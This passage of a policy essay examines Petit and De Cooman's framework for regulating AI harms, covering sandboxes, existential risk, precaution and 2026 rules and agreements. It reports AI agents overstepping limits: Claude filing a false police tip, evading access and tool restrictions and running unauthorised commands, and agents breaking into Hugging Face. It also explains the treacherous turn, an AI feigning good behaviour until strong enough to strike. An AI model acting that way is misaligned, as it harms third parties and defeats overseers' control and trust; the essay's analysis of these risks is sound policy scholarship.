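For systemic effects, Petit and De Cooman want governments to estimate the costs and benefits of several possible rules, try them in dedicated zones, and measure the results. This approach is meant to give early regulators the knowledge they lack, while the technology is still easy to change.

Petit and De Cooman take as their model Japan's Tokku system of special zones, where the government relaxes national rules. The first zone for robots, in Fukuoka and Kitakyushu, dates from 2003. Developers could test robots on public roads there, which traffic law made difficult elsewhere.

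The AI Act's closest equivalent is the regulatory sandbox. A company develops or tests an AI system for a limited time under the supervision of a national authority, following a plan they have agreed on. If the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it faces no administrative fines, but it remains liable for damage to other people, who can still take it to court. The Act originally gave every member state until August 2026 to have at least one sandbox running.

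Petit and De Cooman wanted to compare possible rules, whereas a sandbox mostly helps a company fit its product to rules the EU has already adopted. Regulators may still learn from it which rules work badly.

Trials in a small area also suit some harms much better than others. Regulators could learn from a few months of testing in one city that delivery robots block wheelchair users, but they would learn little about how automation affects national wages or about the loss of privacy once nearly everyone is under observation, both of which are the paper's examples of systemic harm. The American states that Harcourt and colleagues describe provide larger trials, but nobody designs these as experiments, so it is harder to tell what a state's law achieved.

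### Two cases from 2026

Petit and De Cooman admit that their classification is imperfect. For example, they treat a driverless car malfunction that seriously injures a bystander as neither a discrete nor a systemic harm. The accident is personal, random and rare, but they think the effect on the victim's family and the evidence of a safety defect raise concerns too wide for a discrete harm. It is also not frequent, local or unsustainable, so they don't call it systemic.

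This doesn't follow from the paper's definitions. One property is enough to make a harm discrete, so the accident is discrete. If other cars run the same faulty software, further accidents are predictable, and the harm is also systemic. Two events in 2026 show how easily a harm can fall into both categories.

On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, falsely indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it more than eleven weeks later, when Anthropic told them.

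A court could have done very little about this incident, even though it looks like a textbook discrete harm, with one form, a random website and no serious consequences. Nobody had suffered a loss worth suing over. In Pennsylvania it is a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence when you know that you have none, but apparently no person here had that knowledge. The police said technology companies must take all appropriate steps to prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

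Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) makes the tip look less isolated. The company found Claude submitting sensitive forms, using a software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and said that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task.

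Once a developer has seen such a tendency, more incidents are predictable, so the false tip also counts as a systemic harm. That needn't lead to heavy regulation. A duty to look for such actions and promptly notify whoever is affected would probably have helped the Philadelphia police more than a lawsuit.

In a more serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

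The harm is discrete if one looks only at Hugging Face. But Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) reports that a Google model gained access to three companies' systems during a security test, and that Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

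Whether such break-ins are rare or frequent depends on how one counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity that found four break-ins. Many of the transcripts had nothing to do with cybersecurity, so the resulting rate of roughly one in 120 million means little. One can also count by company, and three leading developers disclosed such incidents within about three months. Petit and De Cooman define "frequent" only as repeated, without a threshold or a unit.

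Foreseeability is a more serious difficulty. In an ordinary negligence case, the claimant must show that the defendant could have foreseen the harm. In Petit and De Cooman's scheme, a harm that a well-meaning authority could have foreseen is systemic and calls for public policy. The tests differ slightly because a company may know things that an authority does not. Still, stronger evidence that the attack was foreseeable would help California show negligence but would also make the case less suitable for the courts under the paper's model.

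California could still reasonably sue. When a state brings the case, Spagnoletti's complaint that judges hear about the parties' interests and not the public's is weaker. States can often seek both money and an order about future conduct. Such an order would work much like a rule made in advance, but it would bind only OpenAI, not Google or Anthropic. A court can decide who is responsible for this attack while a legislature decides what all developers must do before the next test. Petit and De Cooman's scheme would be more useful if they treated lawsuits and new rules as compatible and did not make the choice depend on a single label.

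### Starting from the law instead of the harm

The Philadelphia tip did almost no damage, but it exposed a possible gap in the law on false reports that a classification by harm can easily miss. In *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, Liu, Maas and colleagues start instead from what a technology newly allows and how this disrupts the law. They distinguish three possible results: the law develops, for example by gaining new rules; technology displaces the law by taking over some of its work; or the disruption destroys part of the legal order.

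Liu and colleagues object to regulating AI one application at a time, which they compare to whack-a-mole. Lawyers who study autonomous weapons ask who is liable for harm and whether the machine is an actor or an object. Those who study driverless cars face much the same questions, but each group works within its own field. Public attention also tends to follow vivid incidents, which are not always the most serious ones. In 2019, for instance, Virginia banned nonconsensual deepfake pornography, and California and China adopted their own deepfake bans. Liu and colleagues warned, correctly in hindsight, that the focus on fake images and video could lead people to underestimate fake text.

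Petit and De Cooman also reject a law of robot gardeners, but because they think it would be redundant, whereas Liu and colleagues would worry that such a narrow law hides a problem gardening robots share with many other machines.

Their approach is less help to a legislature in setting priorities, since a technology can unsettle a legal doctrine without hurting anybody. But it tests Petit and De Cooman's assumption that courts have the tools to deal with discrete harms. They do in the case of the poisoned cat, whose owner has a loss to prove and someone to sue. The Philadelphia police had neither a clear loss nor an obvious culprit, so the small size of the harm was not reason enough to leave it to the courts.

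## Deciding what to do about existential risk

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that nobody would be left to bring a case after human extinction. Courts would also fail in far smaller disasters. If an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt the company that built it and exceed any plausible insurance.

Economists call a company judgment-proof if its assets are too small to pay for the harm it might cause. In the standard model, by the economist Steven Shavell, a company spends x on care, and more care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h, where h is the whole harm. But a company whose assets, y, are smaller than h can lose only y, so it minimises x + p(x)y and takes too little care. Kovac (2021), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards*, applies this idea to AI that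 develops in ways its designers did not intend.

Suppose a company worth €10 billion could spend €50 million to cut the chance of a €1,000 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth €1 billion to society but only €10 million to the company, which won't pay for it.

Kovac concludes that the debate over controlling such hazards is essentially about efficient safety regulation in advance. This supports Petit and De Cooman's preference for early rules on existential risk but shows a gap in their scheme. A disaster that kills a million people would count as systemic because it does not threaten humanity as a whole, so governments would first try out rules in limited zones. But no government could test rules that way if the disaster must not happen even once.

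### Existential risk in the first four models

Petit and De Cooman's remarks on existential risk under the four existing models are scattered and uneven. They include a thought experiment for the black letter model but little more than a footnote for the emergent model.

In the thought experiment, AI rules the world and people might want a "law of humans" to protect them from machines. Petit and De Cooman think some of us cannot see the need for such a law because existing law assumes that human consciousness is special and makes us superior to machines and animals. As a result, they say, law deals mainly with how people treat machines and hardly at all with how machines treat people. They overstate this, since product safety law exists to protect people from machines. But it does so by putting duties on manufacturers, who would have no power over a machine that ruled the world.

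The footnote cites a 2015 open letter in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. In the ethical model, the equivalent of a ban is a red line that no researcher or company may cross. Red lines are hard to agree on, and Petit and De Cooman report that the EU's High-Level Expert Group failed to adopt any on AI consciousness, autonomous weapons or the scoring of citizens.

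Risk regulation includes the precautionary principle, which lets a government act when nobody can calculate the probability of a disaster. Yet Petit and De Cooman list the fear of a machine takeover among the cultural factors that influence risk regulation. They call this fear the Frankenstein complex and equate it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn". Seven pages later, they use the treacherous turn as a serious reason not to wait. A fear can be both deeply rooted in a culture and justified, but they never say whether they think this one is justified.

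### The treacherous turn

In Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), an AI system cooperates with people while it is weak and attacks without warning once it is strong enough to win. It need not hate anyone to do this. In his best-known example, an AI that runs a paperclip factory converts the Earth, and then much of the observable universe, into paperclips.

Petit and De Cooman describe the strike but leave out the cooperation before it, which matters more to a lawmaker. A system that expected engineers to shut it down for misbehaving would have a reason to behave well, whatever its goals, so years of good conduct would be weak evidence that it was safe.

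Petit and De Cooman introduce the treacherous turn as a case of the Collingridge dilemma, but it is worse than the usual case. A government that waits usually learns what harm a technology does, but with a treacherous turn it might learn nothing until it had lost control. That is a good reason not to rely on trial zones, because a system could pass every trial and still be dangerous.

### Existernalities

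An "existernality", Petit and De Cooman's word for an existential effect, must have four properties at once:

- Global: it strikes across all regions, populations and societies.
- Improbable: conventional wisdom usually dismisses it as fiction.
- Unpredictable: people have not properly assessed how likely it is or when it might happen.
- Terminal: it could extinguish "humanity as we know it".

Their negative examples include human extinction, a malign superintelligence, and a permanent state of war after the introduction of autonomous weapons. The positive ones include virtual immortality, emulated minds, cosmic exploration, and time travel.

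The phrase "as we know it" covers much more than extinction. Petit and De Cooman follow Michael Gemignani, who wrote in 1984 about acts that destroy lives and property on a large scale and acts that destroy the philosophical and ethical foundations of society. Gemignani asked whether the law should forbid machines that determine guilt or innocence from taking human form. A humanoid robot judge may be a bad idea, but it would not end humanity, and a legislature could abolish it the following year. Some of the examples also don't fit the definition. Diplomats at the United Nations had been discussing autonomous weapons for years by 2020, so few people can have dismissed them as fiction.

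Petit and De Cooman would let governments regulate existernalities before any experiment, use or accident. Since the threat is global, international organisations should ideally decide, but they often deadlock, as the UN did over autonomous weapons. A regional body such as the EU might be a better place to start. Some of the expert input they want could come from standard-setting organisations. Petit and De Cooman conclude only that societies should "consider" acting in advance, which is much more cautious than the argument they make for it.

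### The error-cost argument

A government makes a type I error if it acts against an existential risk that isn't real, and a type II error if it fails to act against one that is. Petit and De Cooman point out that a type II error always has existential consequences, while a type I error need not. A type II error is also irreversible, because nobody would be left to correct it. They conclude that this "excuses any and every type I error".

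Irreversibility justifies spending a great deal on protection, but even an enormous loss justifies only some type I errors. Petit and De Cooman give no figures, so these are invented. Suppose a rule costs €100 billion and halves the risk of extinction, a loss valued at €1,000 trillion. If p is the probability of extinction without the rule, the rule's expected benefit is half of p times €1,000 trillion. The benefit equals the cost when p is 0.02%, or one in 5,000. At a probability of 1%, the rule is worth €5 trillion, fifty times its cost. At one in 100,000, it is worth only €5 billion, a twentieth of its cost.

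To excuse all of them, one has to treat the loss as infinite. Any probability above zero then justifies any finite cost, so the argument can support contradictory rules. For example, one rule might forbid companies to publish their most powerful models, to keep them from terrorists, while another might require publication, to stop a single company from seizing power. Each rule might prevent a catastrophe, so an infinite loss would justify both, even though no company could obey both.

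The argument also fails when a precaution adds to the danger. If the most careful countries banned advanced AI, less careful ones might build it first, and a type I error could then cause the extinction that the ban was meant to prevent. Petit and De Cooman say the cost of a type I error is "not necessarily" existential, which leaves open that it sometimes is, yet they excuse type I errors even in those cases.

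Positive existernalities create a further difficulty, because a needless ban could deprive people of something like virtual immortality. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting from the standpoint of people alive today. To use made-up numbers, if someone would live another 40 years without superintelligence and another 400 if it goes well, developing it gives them an average of 80 more years even with an 80% chance of immediate death.

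The result depends on counting only people who already exist. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, and Bostrom writes in his introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he left the aim of minimising existential risk for future work. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances, although at 58 he is one of the people who might benefit. Petit and De Cooman do not discuss whether future generations count, though their argument from irreversibility is strongest if they do.

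### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

Cass Sunstein's objection that precautions carry their own risks applies here too. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he explained why people still think the precautionary principle gives guidance. They overlook some of the risks, and they may picture the disaster without asking how likely it is. A policy of excusing every type I error likewise ignores the disaster's probability.

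Sunstein nevertheless defends precaution against catastrophe. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives three reasons:

- People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses.
- Politicians may put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future.
- Regulators sometimes know what could happen without knowing how likely it is.

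In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) adds that when a harm is irreversible and poorly understood, regulators should buy an "option" to prevent it later. For AI, this might mean paying now for a reliable way to shut down large data centres. The treacherous turn limits the value of such an option, because a government might have to use it before seeing any harm.

Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for cases in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot give their probabilities. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites work by Martin Weitzman and others to support aggressive precaution when uncertainty about a catastrophe is this deep. Australian Treasury (2026), a lecture by a government minister, explains that the subject is awkward for economists because their usual tools suit marginal changes and risks that a market can price.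 Petit and De Cooman have the same problem because they take the idea of an externality from those tools.

The maximin rule selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which makes it one way to choose without probabilities. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein discusses the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's defence of the rule. If option A gives you either $100 or a bullet, and option B gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist, maximin recommends B. Gardiner borrows three conditions for using the rule from John Rawls, which are that nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the chooser cares little about the gains given up. He adds that the threat must be credible.

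AI does not easily meet the condition about gains because, as Sunstein notes, eliminating its worst cases would mean losing extraordinary benefits in money, health and safety. Gardiner's demand for a credible threat also conflicts with Petit and De Cooman's definition, under which an existernality must be something people dismiss as fiction.

Sunstein also imagines a society that faces ten, twenty or a thousand possible catastrophes. It could remove each at a high price, but paying for one might leave nothing for the others. This is probably the best reply to the claim that irreversibility excuses every type I error, because money and political effort spent on an imaginary threat to humanity can't be used against a real one.

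Sunstein still reaches a conclusion fairly close to Petit and De Cooman's. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when a genuine catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting would be unwise, even if some measures may prove excessive. Unlike them, he first wants to know how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much society would lose by preventing it.

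### Black swans and forecasts

Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk, uses "black swan" for an event that lies outside normal expectations, has an extreme impact and seems explainable only afterwards. When Petit and De Cooman criticise knee-jerk regulation, they call preparing for black swans a waste of time and resources and recommend "learning to learn". The Asian tsunami of 2004 alerted the world to undersea earthquakes, but some people did not see the danger to nuclear power stations until 2011. Yet eight pages later, Petit and De Cooman describe existernalities as black swans and want to regulate them in advance.

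The two positions are partly compatible if "learning to learn" means general preparations, such as reporting incidents and practising emergency shutdowns. But people can learn from a disaster only if they survive it. Petit and De Cooman could make an exception for black swans that would end humanity, though they would still have to explain how to write a rule against something nobody can foresee. It would be simpler to stop calling a machine takeover a black swan, since people have been expecting one for a long time, whatever its probability. Petit and De Cooman themselves trace the fear back to *Frankenstein*, and Bostrom's book came out six years before their paper.

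By 2026 some prominent researchers also thought an existential catastrophe from AI was fairly likely. The Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. In November, according to Forbes Australia, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

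In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan instead emphasise the resilience of society, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects.

Petit and De Cooman's definition of an existernality has the odd result that better evidence of danger, such as forecasts like Hubinger's, would lead to a weaker response. When leading experts put a risk above 10%, conventional wisdom no longer dismisses it as fiction, and it is at least partly predictable, so it stops being an existernality. Its predictability would make it a systemic harm instead, and governments would go back to testing rules in trial zones.

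In footnote 131, Petit and De Cooman allow for "imminent" existernalities that are no longer unpredictable. This only partly fixes the definition, because such a risk must still be improbable, and it contradicts their statement that an existernality must be global, terminal, improbable and unpredictable. A better definition would keep only "global" and "terminal", which describe the harm. The other two properties describe what people believe about the harm, and those forecasts are better used to decide how much to spend on preventing it.

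Hubinger's figure is a judgement, not a measured frequency, and Sunstein doubts that anyone has a sound basis for choosing between, say, 10% and 40%. But a government may not have to choose, because in the invented example the €100 billion rule pays for itself at any probability above 0.02%. It is worth adopting whether the risk is 1% or 40%. Sunstein recommends this method, called breakeven analysis, when regulators can at least put bounds on their uncertainty.

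The weakest assumption in the example is that the rule halves the risk. Kapoor and colleagues emphasize resilience, and the same money might do more good protecting hospitals and power grids than restricting AI development.

### Rules and commitments in 2026

The EU, a regional body, has come closest to what Petit and De Cooman proposed. Its AI Act puts duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models before those models have caused any harm. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

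The Act's category of "systemic risk" covers some of what Petit and De Cooman call existential risk. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice to help developers comply. It lists loss of control over AI as one of four risks that developers must always assess. The others are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

Independent experts drafted the code, much as Petit and De Cooman would have wanted. Companies that sign it agree to proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, but they largely define "acceptable" themselves. Meta declined to sign, although the Act's duties apply to companies whether or not they sign the code.

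These duties apply to individual models, which could be a weakness. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* that applying the precautionary principle to a single decision can lead to the opposite conclusion from applying it to a series of decisions. Suppose a regulator stops any model that adds more than 0.1% to the risk of extinction. A hundred models that each add 0.01% would all pass, although together they would add about 1%. The principle doesn't specify whether the regulator should judge each model or the series.

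Vredenburgh also uses Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as nuclear war, and accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, AI gradually weakens connected institutions until a shock makes them collapse, much as banks became fragile before a financial crisis by holding less and less cash. Petit and De Cooman's categories don't fit this process well, because each step looks like an ordinary systemic harm while the outcome could be terminal. Vredenburgh suggests monitoring the whole system and testing its resilience, as central banks do with stress tests.

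Two agreements from the autumn of 2026 are voluntary. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September. In December, Reuters reported that six of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web, they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

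Agreements that leave out major developers may do little about a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that a higher risk of existential catastrophe does not by itself stop competitors from racing to build advanced AI. That strengthens the case for global rules, which Petit and De Cooman considered the natural solution but hard to achieve. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, Al Jazeera reported.
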